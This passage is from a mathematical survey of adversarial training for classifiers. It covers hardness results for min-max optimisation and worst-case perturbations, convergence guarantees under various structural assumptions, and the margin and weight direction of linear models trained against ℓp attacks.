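All these constructions use many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest case, in which θ and δ are single numbers between 0 and 1. It proves that finding an approximate fixed point of GDA is CLS-hard, and that every deterministic algorithm needs at least order ε^(−1/2) queries on some loss with a bounded smoothness constant.

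For the query bound, they draw a path on an N × N grid from the bottom left corner that moves only right or up. They assign values to the grid points so that GDA has no approximate fixed point except at the end of the path, and interpolate smoothly between these values. An algorithm has to follow the path to find its end, which takes order N queries. Scaling the grid down to the unit square makes the accuracy about 0.01/N², which gives the bound. For CLS-hardness, they take a graph whose vertices have potentials and place the vertices along the diagonal in order of potential. Every directed edge can then run right and up to its target, with some local rerouting where two paths cross.

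The exponent depends on how one measures accuracy. Under the definition of a first-order Nash pair with accuracy ε, the same construction gives only ε^(−1/3).

Two-variable problems can still be solved to moderate accuracy by checking a grid of order ε⁻² points, because a fixed point exists in the square and the GDA map changes only gradually. The hardness result rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in log(1/ε), which would need little extra work for each additional digit of accuracy. Training a classifier doesn't require many digits, so this result matters much less there than the results in high dimension.

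### Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard

The attacker's problem is hard even when the weights are fixed. The primary proof for ReLU networks is in *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which shows that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Sinha and colleagues adapt that proof to show that maximising the loss over a box of perturbations is NP-hard. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an ℓ∞ ball contains any adversarial example is NP-complete, and extends the result to other norms.

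Marro and Lombardi's proof encodes a logical formula in the network. A short construction of this type runs as follows. Take a formula with m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, where a condition is a variable or its negation and the three variables are different. The network's input has one coordinate aᵢ for each variable. The clean input is ½ in every coordinate and r = ½, so the attacker can choose any aᵢ between 0 and 1. A clause with conditions l₁, l₂ and l₃, each equal to some aᵢ or 1 − aᵢ, has the value min(1, l₁ + l₂ + l₃). The network computes

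g(a) = (sum of the m clause values) − m Σᵢ min(aᵢ, 1 − aᵢ).

ReLU units can compute both minima, since min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s) and min(a, 1 − a) = a − ReLU(2a − 1) for a between 0 and 1.

Moving a fractional coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1 lowers each clause value by at most the distance moved, and the second term of g makes up for the total loss. So g reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every variable is true or false, and this maximum equals the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. An attack that lifts g above m − ½ therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether one does is the NP-complete problem 3SAT. By the same calculation, every corner is a local maximum of g, so a gradient attack can get stuck at any of them.

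NP-hardness of the exact problem does not exclude good approximations. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) compares the problem to MAX-CUT, an NP-hard graph problem for which a simple algorithm always achieves at least half of the optimum. Exact solutions are also possible for some small networks. Katz and colleagues proved several properties, including some robustness properties, of networks with 300 ReLU units intended for aircraft.

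### What follows for adversarial training

Marro and Lombardi also prove the hardness result that comes closest to a training objective. The problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has permitted weights that keep its prediction the same throughout a ball around a given input. They show that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, …?". Most complexity theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ contains problems harder than any in NP. The proof converts a formula in x and y into a network with x as its weights and y as its input.

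This hardness depends on restricting the weights. If all of them were free, one could set them to zero, and the network would give every input the same label, which no perturbation can change. The problem therefore includes a rule for which weights are valid. As printed, the theorem's condition is an implication that invalid weights would satisfy trivially, so it has to be read as "valid and robust". The problem also leaves out accuracy and training loss. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ is one reason attackers keep breaking new defences. This is plausible, but a worst-case theorem can't establish it, and many of those defences may have failed for more ordinary reasons.

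Applying the usual training loss to the formula network g shows how the first-order Nash condition can differ from conditions on the worst-case loss Φ. All of g is frozen, and the only trainable weight is a new one, w, between 0 and 1, which makes the final output w(g(a) − m + ½). A negative output is correct, and the training loss is logistic, log(1 + e^output).

- If the formula is satisfiable, the worst attack makes the output w/2. Φ is smallest at w = 0, where it equals ln 2, about 0.69.
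- If it is not satisfiable, g never exceeds m − 1, so the output is at most −w/2. Φ is smallest at w = 1, where it is at most 0.47.

Finding the best value of this single weight, or even estimating the minimum of Φ to within 0.1, would therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Poor local minima do not cause this hardness, because Φ either rises or falls over the whole interval and its minimum is its only stationary point.

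A first-order Nash pair, however, takes almost no computation to find. Any true/false assignment, used as the perturbation, is a local maximum for the attacker, so it forms such a pair with w = 1 if it violates some clause and with w = 0 if it satisfies them all. When the formula is satisfiable, most of these pairs can have w = 1, where Φ is largest.

So the PPAD results do not directly apply to a learner who wants a low Φ. But minimizing Φ can itself be NP-hard when the attack problem is nonconcave, even with only one weight. Efficient training may still be possible when the losses or data have helpful structure, or when the goal is weaker than both minimizing Φ and solving the problem in the PPAD results.

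Whether actual training problems are among the hard ones is a separate matter. None of the PPAD proofs builds its function from a network and a dataset. In adversarial training each perturbation affects the loss on its own example only, while all the examples share the weights, and the hard functions need not have this form. The proofs also concern very large problems and very small errors. The February construction uses

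2⁶⁴ m¹⁴ k² / ρ⁸

copies per node, where k is the number of nodes in the circuit and ρ is the accuracy required for the inequality. Even if m, k and ρ were all 1, that would be about 2 × 10¹⁹ copies, and the proof would require ε to be about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. Sharper constants are probably possible, but as it stands the reduction gives no information about a network with a few million weights at ε = 0.01. Bernasconi and Castiglioni leave open whether the problem stays hard when everything except the dimension is constant.

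Experiments on the attack alone give direct evidence that typical cases are easier than the worst case. Marro and Lombardi computed the exact distance from test images to the nearest input with a different label, for small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best result from seven standard attacks on each image overestimated this distance by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average. The exact computation was feasible only because the networks were small, so the gap for larger networks is unknown.

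## Guarantees for easier goals and for problems with extra structure

Polynomial-time guarantees are possible for easier goals or under extra assumptions about the loss. How useful they are depends on whether reaching the easier goal still makes a network robust, and whether a network could satisfy the assumptions.

### Local minimax points

In ordinary minimisation, the usual easier goal is a local minimum. In adversarial training the attacker moves second, so a local version of the problem has to specify how far the attacker may move in response to the learner. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, let this distance shrink to zero. In an equivalent form of their definition, (θ*, δ*) is a *local minimax point* of the loss f if

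- δ* is a local maximum of f(θ*, δ), and
- for every small enough t > 0, θ* is a local minimum of the function max over ‖δ − δ*‖ ≤ t of f(θ, δ).

*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes the learner's part as "infinitesimal robust optimization". One example is the loss −θ² + 5θδ − δ² at (0, 0). If the attacker stays at δ = 0, the learner can lower the loss to −θ² by moving, so (0, 0) is not even a local Nash equilibrium. But an attacker who answers θ with δ = θ raises the loss to 3θ², so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

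Such points need not exist. Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020), in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, give an example from Jin and colleagues in which the loss is δ² − 2θδ and both variables lie between −1 and 1. The loss is convex in δ, so the attacker's only local maxima are at δ = 1 and δ = −1. At δ = 1 the loss is 1 − 2θ. An attacker who can move only a little stays there, so the learner can lower the loss by raising θ until θ = 1, where δ = 1 stops being a local maximum. By symmetry, the same argument applies at δ = −1. The global solution is θ = 0, since Φ(θ) = 1 + 2|θ|, but a learner who considers only small responses by the attacker would leave it.

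Jin and colleagues prove that a global solution is also a local minimax point if, for every θ, all the attacker's local maxima are global and the loss is strongly concave near them. They also show that as the attacker's step size grows without limit relative to the learner's, the stable limit points of gradient descent-ascent (GDA) become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. This result describes where GDA can end up if it converges, but GDA may still cycle.

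Another of their theorems locates the difficulty. Suppose some oracle returns attacks whose loss is within a of the maximum. Then T weight updates, each at the perturbation the oracle returned, give

E‖∇Φ_λ(θ)‖² ≤ C/√T + 4La,

where Φ_λ is the Moreau envelope of Φ, L is the smoothness constant and C does not depend on T or a. No concavity is needed. A slope of ε takes order ε⁻⁴ updates and attacks accurate to about ε²/(8L), which is 0.0000125 for ε = 0.01 and L = 1. So for stationarity of Φ, the attacker's problem is the whole obstacle, and it is natural to replace the ideal attacker with one that a computer could run.

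### An attacker who can only climb

Mangoubi and Vishnoi restrict the attacker to *greedy paths*. A unit-speed path in δ is ε-greedy if, at every point, the loss along the path either has slope above ε, or has slope at least −ε and second derivative above √(Hε), where H is the Lipschitz constant of the loss's second derivatives. The function g(θ, δ) is the highest loss that the attacker can reach from δ along such a path. A *greedy adversarial equilibrium* is a pair (θ*, δ*) in which δ* is an approximate local maximum for the attacker and θ* is an approximate local minimum of g(·, δ*).

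The second part needs care because g can jump. For the loss cos(θ + δ) sin(2θ + 2δ) − e^(−θ²), a tiny change in θ can open a path to another peak and raise g by 0.77. Mangoubi and Vishnoi therefore average g over Gaussian noise in θ. Since averaging alone can shift a local minimum, they first cap g at its value at θ*. The resulting smooth function must have a gradient of at most ε and no curvature below −√ε.

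Their algorithm works as follows:

1. From the current δ, climb to an approximate local maximum, following the gradient where it is large and otherwise the direction of greatest upward curvature.
2. Search for new weights by noisy descent, rerunning the climb for each candidate, until the loss at the end of the climb has fallen by at least some γ.
3. Move δ to the end of that climb and return to step 2. If the search finds no such weights, stop.

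The loss at the end of the climb never rises. Step 2 lowers it by γ, and step 3 leaves it unchanged because a climb that starts at a local maximum stays there. If the loss lies between −b and b, the algorithm stops after at most 2b/γ rounds, so it cannot cycle as GDA does. Mangoubi and Vishnoi prove that, with probability at least 9/10, it finds an equilibrium from any starting point. The number of evaluations is polynomial in 1/ε, b, H, the dimension and the inverse width of the noise, but they don't give the exponent. The learner uses only loss values, not the gradient in θ, so the amount of computation grows with the number of weights. The attacker needs second derivatives. The theorem allows perturbations of any size, so it doesn't cover a hard radius r.

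With the curvature condition, the attacker no longer gets stuck at (5, 0) in the loss (δθ)². The gradient in δ is zero there, but the second derivative is 50, so a greedy path leads away from δ = 0. In *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Min-Max Optimization*, Mangoubi, Sachdeva and Vishnoi (2020) drop this condition to get a method that needs only gradients. Without it, (5, 0) counts as an equilibrium again. They tested the method on generative adversarial networks, which train a network that produces images against one that tries to detect them, but not on robust classifiers.

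Even with the curvature condition, an equilibrium can be bad for the learner. Mangoubi and Vishnoi extend the loss δ² − 2θδ to the whole plane by reflection and smooth its corners. Starting from θ = 0 and δ = 1, raising θ lowers the loss while the attacker stays at the local maximum δ = 1. The dip that keeps the attacker there disappears only when θ is almost 1, which opens a path to δ = −1. Just before that point, there is a greedy adversarial equilibrium where the loss is near −1 but the worst-case loss is near 3, its highest value for any θ.

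### Differentiating through a fixed attack

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, go further and fix the attacker's algorithm. Let A(θ) be the perturbation that the algorithm returns for weights θ, for example after K steps of gradient ascent from a random start. The learner minimises f(θ, A(θ)), whose gradient is

∇θf(θ, A(θ)) + DA(θ)ᵀ ∇δf(θ, A(θ)),

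where DA(θ) is the derivative of the attack's output with respect to the weights. Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the first term. For the loss (δθ)² with θ = 1 and a single ascent step of size 0.5, the second term is as large as the first.

If f and A are both smooth, this is an ordinary minimisation problem, and stochastic gradient descent finds an ε-stationary point in order ε⁻⁴ updates. The theory also covers an attacker that runs several algorithms and keeps the best result. The goal is then to make the gradient of the Moreau envelope small, and if the algorithms are deterministic, a proximal method needs only order ε⁻³ gradients, up to logarithmic factors. Each ascent step of size η can magnify a change in the weights by a factor of 1 + ηL, so the smoothness constants in the bounds grow exponentially with the number of steps K. With ηL = 1, ten steps and all other constants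 set to one, the theorem requires about 9 × 10²¹ updates at ε = 0.01. This falls to 3 × 10¹⁴ if the loss is concave in δ, and to 1.6 × 10⁹ if the attack ignores the weights. Fiez and colleagues believe that such growth is rare in practice, and the gradient norms they measured on MNIST did not grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Projection also breaks the smoothness assumption, because clipping a coordinate at r puts a kink in A. The MNIST experiment therefore used ten steps of gradient ascent without projection, at a learning rate of 4. Training on the full gradient gave higher accuracy under gradient-ascent and Adam attacks than training on the first term alone, and both did much better than ordinary training. Because the perturbations had no hard radius, these accuracies are not comparable with those for PGD at r = 0.3.

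My main reservation applies to any fixed attack A, projected or not. As long as A(θ) is a permitted perturbation, f(θ, A(θ)) never exceeds the true worst-case loss, so the learner is minimising a lower bound on that loss.

 The second term of the gradient even rewards weights that make the attack fail.

### The weak Minty condition

The alternative is to keep the Nash pair as the goal and assume more about the loss. Write u = (θ, δ) and F(u) = (∇θf, −∇δf), so that GDA moves along −F(u). Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, assume that some stationary pair u* satisfies

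⟨F(u), u − u*⟩ ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(u)‖² for all u,

with 0 ≤ ρ < 1/(4L). For ρ = 0 this is the Minty condition, under which the GDA direction never points away from u*. The weak version allows it to point away slightly. Their method, EG+, is an extragradient method whose trial step is longer than its actual step:

u′ = u − F(u)/L,  then  u⁺ = u − F(u′)/(2L).

The proof is short. Since F is L-Lipschitz, F(u′) differs from F(u) by at most ‖F(u)‖, which implies ⟨F(u′), F(u)⟩ ≥ ½‖F(u′)‖². Expanding ‖u⁺ − u*‖² and applying the condition at u′ then gives

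‖u⁺ − u*‖² ≤ ‖u − u*‖² − (1/(2L))(1/(2L) − ρ)‖F(u′)‖².

Each round brings the iterate closer to u*, by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient. If ρ is below 1/(4L), the method reaches some u′ with ‖F(u′)‖ ≤ ε within 8L²‖u₀ − u*‖²/ε² rounds, where u₀ is the starting pair.

This version has no constraints, but *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) extends it to constrained problems with the same rate. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, also handle constraints, allow a wider range of ρ, and give examples in this class on which many existing algorithms cycle. When gradients are noisy, the usual remedy of shrinking all the steps no longer works. Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023), in *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*,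 instead keep the trial step fixed and shrink only the actual step.

Symmetry makes the condition hard for a network to satisfy. Swapping two hidden units with different weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so it turns u* into a second stationary pair, u₀. Near u₀, F(u) is approximately J(u − u₀), where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. If J is invertible, some u close to u₀ has F(u) ≈ −s(u₀ − u*) for a small s > 0. The left side of the condition is then about −s‖u₀ − u*‖², while the right side is of order s², so the condition fails. If J is singular, as is common in large networks, the condition can hold only if no small change in u gives F(u) a first-order component along u₀ − u*. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) also describes Minty-type conditions as restrictive and rarely satisfied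 in modern applications.

Even when the condition holds, the result may be useless for robustness. The loss (δθ)² satisfies the condition with ρ = 0 and u* = (0, 0), because the two terms of ⟨F(u), u⟩ are 2δ²θ² and −2δ²θ², which cancel. But (5, 0) is also a stationary pair, so EG+ does not move if it starts there.

### Conditions that exclude bad stationary points

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition deals with this problem, since it makes every flat point optimal. In its two-sided form, it holds for the attacker with a constant μ₂ and also for the learner: for every fixed δ,

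½‖∇θf(θ, δ)‖² ≥ μ₁(f(θ, δ) − min over w of f(w, δ)).

Φ then satisfies the same condition. At a worst perturbation δ*, the gradient of Φ is ∇θf(θ, δ*), and the minimum of f(w, δ*) over w is at most the minimum of Φ. So ½‖∇Φ(θ)‖² ≥ μ₁(Φ(θ) − min Φ), and a small gradient implies a nearly minimal worst-case loss. Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, prove that GDA with alternating steps converges geometrically, taking on the order of κ³ log(1/ε) rounds when μ₁ = μ₂ = L/κ.

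The learner's half fails at θ = 0 for a network with a hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units and no biases, because every gradient is zero there but the loss is not minimal. The attacker's half fails at any image where the model's confidence in the correct label peaks, because the gradient in δ is zero there but the loss, which the attacker is trying to maximize, is at a local minimum. Training a model to be confident on its training images tends to create such points.

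Li, Zhu and So (2025) ask for structure mainly on the attacker's side. Their *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* replaces the PL condition with the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality, which also works with constraints:

(size of the attacker's constrained gradient) ≥ μ(Φ(θ) − f(θ, δ))^a, with 0 ≤ a < 1.

The exponent a = ½ corresponds to the PL condition. The learner's objective may be a convex function of a smooth map, so it need not be smooth. The algorithm pulls the weights toward a moving centre, and the proof balances the learner's progress against the error from an attack that lags behind. The algorithm reaches both stationary points of Φ and first-order Nash pairs in order ε^(−2 max(2a, 1)) iterations, which is ε⁻² for a ≤ ½ and ε⁻³ for a = ¾.

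The inequality fails for any network on which PGD can get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global, because at that point the left side is zero and the right side isn't. For example, the network that encodes a logical formula has a local maximum at every corner of the box. The inequality is more likely to hold when the learner faces finitely many fixed perturbations, because the attacker's objective is then linear in the mixing weights.

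### Small perturbation sets

Ostrovskii and colleagues assume that the perturbation set is small, but nothing about the shape of the loss beyond smoothness. If the set contained a single point, training would be ordinary minimisation. They study how large the set can be before its small size stops helping, and they allow larger sets by replacing the loss with its Taylor expansion in δ.

Take the linear expansion around the clean image, with g(θ) = ∇δf(θ, 0). For an ℓ∞ ball of radius r, the maximum of the expanded loss has a formula:

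Φ̂(θ) = f(θ, 0) + r‖g(θ)‖₁.

The learner no longer has to solve the attacker's problem and instead minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on the input gradient. The remaining step is to show that a stationary point of Φ̂ is nearly stationary for Φ.

Let R be the largest Euclidean length of a permitted perturbation, and let L_θθ, L_θδ and L_δδ be the Lipschitz constants of the gradients, as before. Taylor's theorem bounds the difference between Φ and Φ̂ by e = L_δδR²/2. To turn this into a bound on slopes, let p minimise Φ(w) + λ‖w − θ‖² over w, and let p̂ minimise the same expression with Φ̂. The constant λ is slightly above L_θθ, so that both expressions are λ-strongly convex. Each therefore exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖p − p̂‖² at the other's minimiser. Adding these two inequalities cancels the quadratic terms and leaves

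λ‖p − p̂‖² ≤ 2e.

The envelopes of Φ and Φ̂ have slopes 2λ(θ − p) and 2λ(θ − p̂), so these slopes differ by at most √(8λe) = 2R√(λL_δδ). The replacement is safe when R is below the order of ε/√(L_θθL_δδ).

An even simpler bound is that the gradient in θ changes by at most L_θδD across the whole set, where D = 2R is the set's diameter. If L_θδD is small relative to ε, any weights that are nearly stationary for the clean loss are also nearly stationary for Φ, so ordinary training already meets the target. The linear expansion improves on this only when L_θδ is larger than √(L_θθL_δδ).

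When L_θδ is the smaller of the two, the algorithm that Ostrovskii and colleagues analyse for the linear case finds the perturbation that maximises the linear model, then takes a descent step at that perturbation. For an ℓ∞ ball, this is training with the fast gradient sign method, so single-step adversarial training has a convergence proof when r is very small. The table gives the largest diameter that their theorems allow at ε = 0.01 with all other constants set to one.

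| Expansion in δ | Largest D | Order of the gradient count |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (one fixed perturbation) | 0.0004 | ε⁻² |
| Linear | 0.00005 | ε⁻² |
| Quadratic, ℓ2 ball only | 0.04 | ε^(−13/3) |

The linear row is below the constant one only because its proof has larger numerical constants. The quadratic expansion allows D of order ε^(2/3), but maximising a quadratic over an ℓ∞ ball is NP-hard in general, and the cubic problem is also intractable. Ostrovskii and colleagues also prove that the thresholds are nearly the best possible for this approach. The loss (δθ)², for which the quadratic expansion is exact, shows how the linear expansion can fail beyond its threshold. The linear expansion at δ = 0 is zero for every θ, so every θ looks stationary, even though the slope of Φ is 2r²θ.

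Radii used in practice are far larger. For CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255, D is about 3.5, more than 8,000 times the limit in the first row. Even a change of one brightness level per pixel gives D = 0.43, about a thousand times that limit. For MNIST with r = 0.3, D is 16.8. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, a common choice for CIFAR-10, has D = 1, about 27 times the quadratic limit. Setting the constants to one is arbitrary, but for the first theorem to cover CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255 and ε = 0.01, L_θδ would have to be about 0.0001. The attack would then barely change the gradient with respect to the weights. That is hard to reconcile with ordinary networks losing all their accuracy at this radius, unless stationarity of Φ has very little to do with robustness.

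### Giving the attacker a different objective

In all these formulations, the attacker maximises the same loss that the learner minimises. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a mistake when the loss is a surrogate for classification error. The learner can reasonably minimise cross-entropy because it is an upper bound on the error, but an attacker who maximises that bound may not increase the error at all.

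Suppose a classifier with three classes assigns probability 0.40 to the correct label and 0.30 to each of the others under one perturbation. Under another, it assigns 0.45 to the correct label and 0.50 and 0.05 to the others. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it is higher for the first perturbation (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second causes an error.

In their formulation, the attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one. The algorithm runs a separate attack for each wrong class, nine per image on CIFAR-10, and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The learner then takes a cross-entropy step at that perturbation. If the maximisation is exact, this perturbation fools the classifier whenever any permitted perturbation does. The fraction of training images open to attack is then at most the average loss at these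 perturbations divided by ln 2. This bound is never worse than Φ/ln 2, because Φ uses the largest loss for each image.

Exact maximisation is still intractable in general. With two classes, cross-entropy increases with the margin, so maximising the margin is equivalent to maximising the loss and just as hard. With more classes, Danskin's theorem no longer justifies the learner's step. The perturbation maximises the margin but usually not the loss, so its dependence on θ adds a term to the gradient of the learner's objective, like the second term in the gradient of Fiez and colleagues. The algorithm omits this term, and Robey and colleagues give no convergence rate that accounts for the omission. Their evidence for the training method is experimental. The method reached about the same robustness as standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy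 that often begins late in training.

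## Linear models, where the worst attack has a formula

For a linear classifier, the signs of the weights determine the worst perturbation, so the attacker does not need gradient steps. Adversarial training then becomes ordinary minimisation of a convex function, and it is possible to prove results about the loss, the margin and the direction of the weights after t steps.

### The worst attack

Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩. The score y⟨θ, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is correct, and a perturbation δ changes it by Σⱼ yθⱼδⱼ. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can choose each coordinate separately. The best choice is δⱼ = −y·r·sign(θⱼ), which lowers the score by r|θⱼ|. Over all coordinates, the attack lowers the score by

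r Σⱼ |θⱼ| = r‖θ‖₁,

which is the same amount for every training example.

The formula extends to other norms. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) use Hölder's inequality to show that an ℓp attack lowers the score by r‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so an ℓ2 attack lowers the score by r‖θ‖₂.

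With the logistic loss and ℓ∞ attacks, the worst-case loss is therefore

Φ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ + r‖θ‖₁)).

The exponent is convex in θ, and log(1 + eᵘ) is convex and increasing in u, so Φ is convex and has no poor local minima. A single step of the fast gradient sign method finds the worst attack, so more PGD steps cannot improve it.

However, Φ is not smooth. At any θ with θⱼ = 0, both signs of δⱼ give the same loss but different gradients, so Φ has a kink there. Under ℓ2 attacks, the only kink is at θ = 0. This difference between the norms strongly affects convergence.

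### Two training points

Feng and Paudice use a data set with the points (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and r = 1/4. Some weights give both points a positive score even after the worst attack. Doubling such weights doubles every attacked score and lowers the loss, so Φ has no minimum. Φ approaches zero as these weights grow without limit, and training finds a direction for the weights.

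Ordinary training tends to the direction with the largest margin, meaning the unit vector whose smallest score on the training data is highest. Here that direction is (2, 1)/√5, which points straight at the harder point, (1/2, 1/4), and has a margin of 0.56. Its ℓ1 norm is 3/√5, so an attack of radius 1/4 removes 0.34 and leaves a robust margin of 0.22.

Adversarial training maximises what is left after the attack. For a unit vector (a, b) with nonnegative entries, the attacked scores are

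a/2 + b/4 − (a + b)/4 = a/4  and  a/2 + b/2 − (a + b)/4 = (a + b)/4.

The smaller of these is a/4, so the best direction is (1, 0), with a robust margin of 0.25. The attacker can completely cancel the harder point's second coordinate, which is exactly 1/4, so any weight on it is wasted. Both classifiers withstand every attack of radius 1/4 on these two points, but ordinary training's direction fails at r = 0.42, while the direction (1, 0) fails only at r = 0.5.

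When r exceeds 0.5, no linear classifier withstands every attack on this data set. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove that Φ then has a unique finite minimiser under the exponential loss, which is closely related to the logistic loss. That minimiser also solves ordinary training with a norm penalty. In this example it is θ = 0, which favours neither label. Often, no linear classifier withstands every attack on data with noisy labels either, and learning from such data raises its own computational problems.

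### How fast the margin grows

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study ℓ2 attacks on data whose largest margin γ exceeds r. They scale the inputs to length at most 1. The main idea of their proof is already visible in a robust version of the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms. Whenever an attacked example has a score of zero or less, it updates

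θ ← θ + yx − rθ/‖θ‖.

Let u be the unit vector with margin γ. Each update raises ⟨θ, u⟩ by at least γ − r, because ⟨yx, u⟩ is at least γ and the last term takes away at most r. Each update also raises ‖θ‖² by at most (1 + r)², because the score that triggered it was not positive. After T updates, T(γ − r) ≤ ⟨θ, u⟩ ≤ ‖θ‖ ≤ √T(1 + r), and so

T ≤ ((1 + r)/(γ − r))².

With γ = 1 and r = 0.9, there are at most 361 updates, after which every training example withstands the attack.

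For logistic regression, general results on convex functions with kinks would give an error of order 1/√t. Charles and colleagues do better because the only kink is at the origin. A perceptron-style argument shows that the weights stay away from the origin after the first step, and Φ is smooth everywhere else. With a small enough constant step size η, the loss falls as

Φ(θₜ) ≤ 1/t + (1/(η(t − 1))) · (1/4 + ln(t)²/(γ − r)²).

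Once the average loss is below ln 2/n, no single example can have a loss above ln 2, so every example withstands the attack. Reaching that loss takes n/(η(γ − r)²) steps up to logarithmic factors, which is polynomial. When r is close to γ, the permitted η shrinks in proportion to γ − r, so the number of steps grows more like 1/(γ − r)³. A version that uses one random example per step has a similar guarantee for the average of its iterates.

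Ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many steps to reach the same margin. In the example, the only training point is (1, 0) and the weights start at (0, c). Ordinary training never changes the second weight, while the first grows only like ln t. To reach margin r, the first weight must be cr/√(1 − r²), which takes about exp(cr/√(1 − r²)) steps of size 1. (The exponent printed in the theorem, c/(1 − r), is too large.) With c = 10 and r = 0.9, ordinary training needs about 930 million steps. Adversarial training at the same radius and step size needs 13, because the attack's term −rθ/‖θ‖ shrinks the useless second weight directly. The theorem covers only step sizes below about 0.05, at which adversarial training would take a few hundred steps.

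This comparison depends on a bad starting point, because from θ = 0 ordinary training on this data set finds the best direction in one step. Still, the margin typically grows slowly in ordinary training. In experiments on the Iris flower data, Charles and colleagues found that adversarial training quickly reached a margin of about r and then slowed down.

Adversarial examples alone do not guarantee fast convergence. Suppose that in each round the learner picks any classifier that separates all the original and adversarial examples seen so far. Charles and colleagues show that, even with only two original examples, an unlucky sequence of choices can keep the margin small for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. This can happen because high-dimensional spaces contain exponentially many directions far enough apart that the attacks on one do not rule out the next. Gradient steps avoid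 this problem because each makes progress towards the same u.

### The direction of the weights

Under ℓ2 attacks with r < γ, adversarial and ordinary training converge to the same direction. The attack lowers the margin of every unit vector by r, so the same direction still has the largest margin. But adversarial training can converge much faster. Li and colleagues show that tuning r to the number of steps T makes the error in direction fall as 1/√T, up to logarithms, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training.

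A rough calculation explains the gain. If θ has length s along the best direction, the attacked loss is about exp(−(γ − r)s), and a step of size 1 adds about (γ − r)exp(−(γ − r)s) to the length. After t steps, the length is therefore about

s ≈ ln(1 + (γ − r)²t)/(γ − r).

With γ = 1 and a million steps, the weight length s is about 14 without an attack and about 800 with r = 0.998. Early mistakes in the direction add a component of limited size, which matters less as the weights grow longer. Making γ − r of order 1/√T gives a length of order √T, and hence the faster rate. But this choice of r depends on the data's margin and the training time, not on the attacks a user expects, so the result is more useful for finding the largest-margin classifier than as advice on robustness.

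Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find a matching pattern in test accuracy. They study a mixture of two Gaussian classes as n and d grow in a fixed ratio, and reduce computing the trained classifier's exact accuracy to solving a problem with a few scalar unknowns. When n/d is below a threshold, the data are robustly separable with high probability. In this regime, ℓ2 adversarial training doesn't change accuracy on clean inputs, as one would expect if it leads to the same direction as standard training, but ℓ∞ adversarial training lowers it.

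Under ℓ∞ attacks the direction changes, as it did in the two-point example. The limit is the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin after the worst ℓ∞ attack. Li and colleagues proved that training converges to this direction with an error of order 1/√(ln t), but their proof requires step sizes exponentially small in √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, and e⁻⁵⁵ is about 10⁻²⁴.

Feng and Paudice remove this restriction. Starting from zero, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the same direction, with an error of order ln ln t/ln t. Their proof compares the path of the weights with a reference path close to the limiting direction. Convexity bounds the squared distance between the two by a sum of loss differences plus the sum of all squared step lengths. The steps get shorter as the loss falls, and the sum of their squared lengths stays finite for any step size.

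The two-point data set shows that this rate is the best possible. Both weights are positive after the first step, so the attack always moves the points to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). Write a = θ₁/4 and b = θ₂/4, so that the attacked scores are a and a + b. When the scores are large, the points contribute to the gradient in proportion to e⁻ᵃ and e^(−a−b). Both points increase a, but only the second increases b, so

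db/da = e⁻ᵇ/(1 + e⁻ᵇ) = 1/(eᵇ + 1).

The solution is eᵇ + b = a + constant, which makes b roughly ln a. Since a grows like ln t, the ratio θ₂/θ₁, which should be zero, is about ln ln t/ln t.

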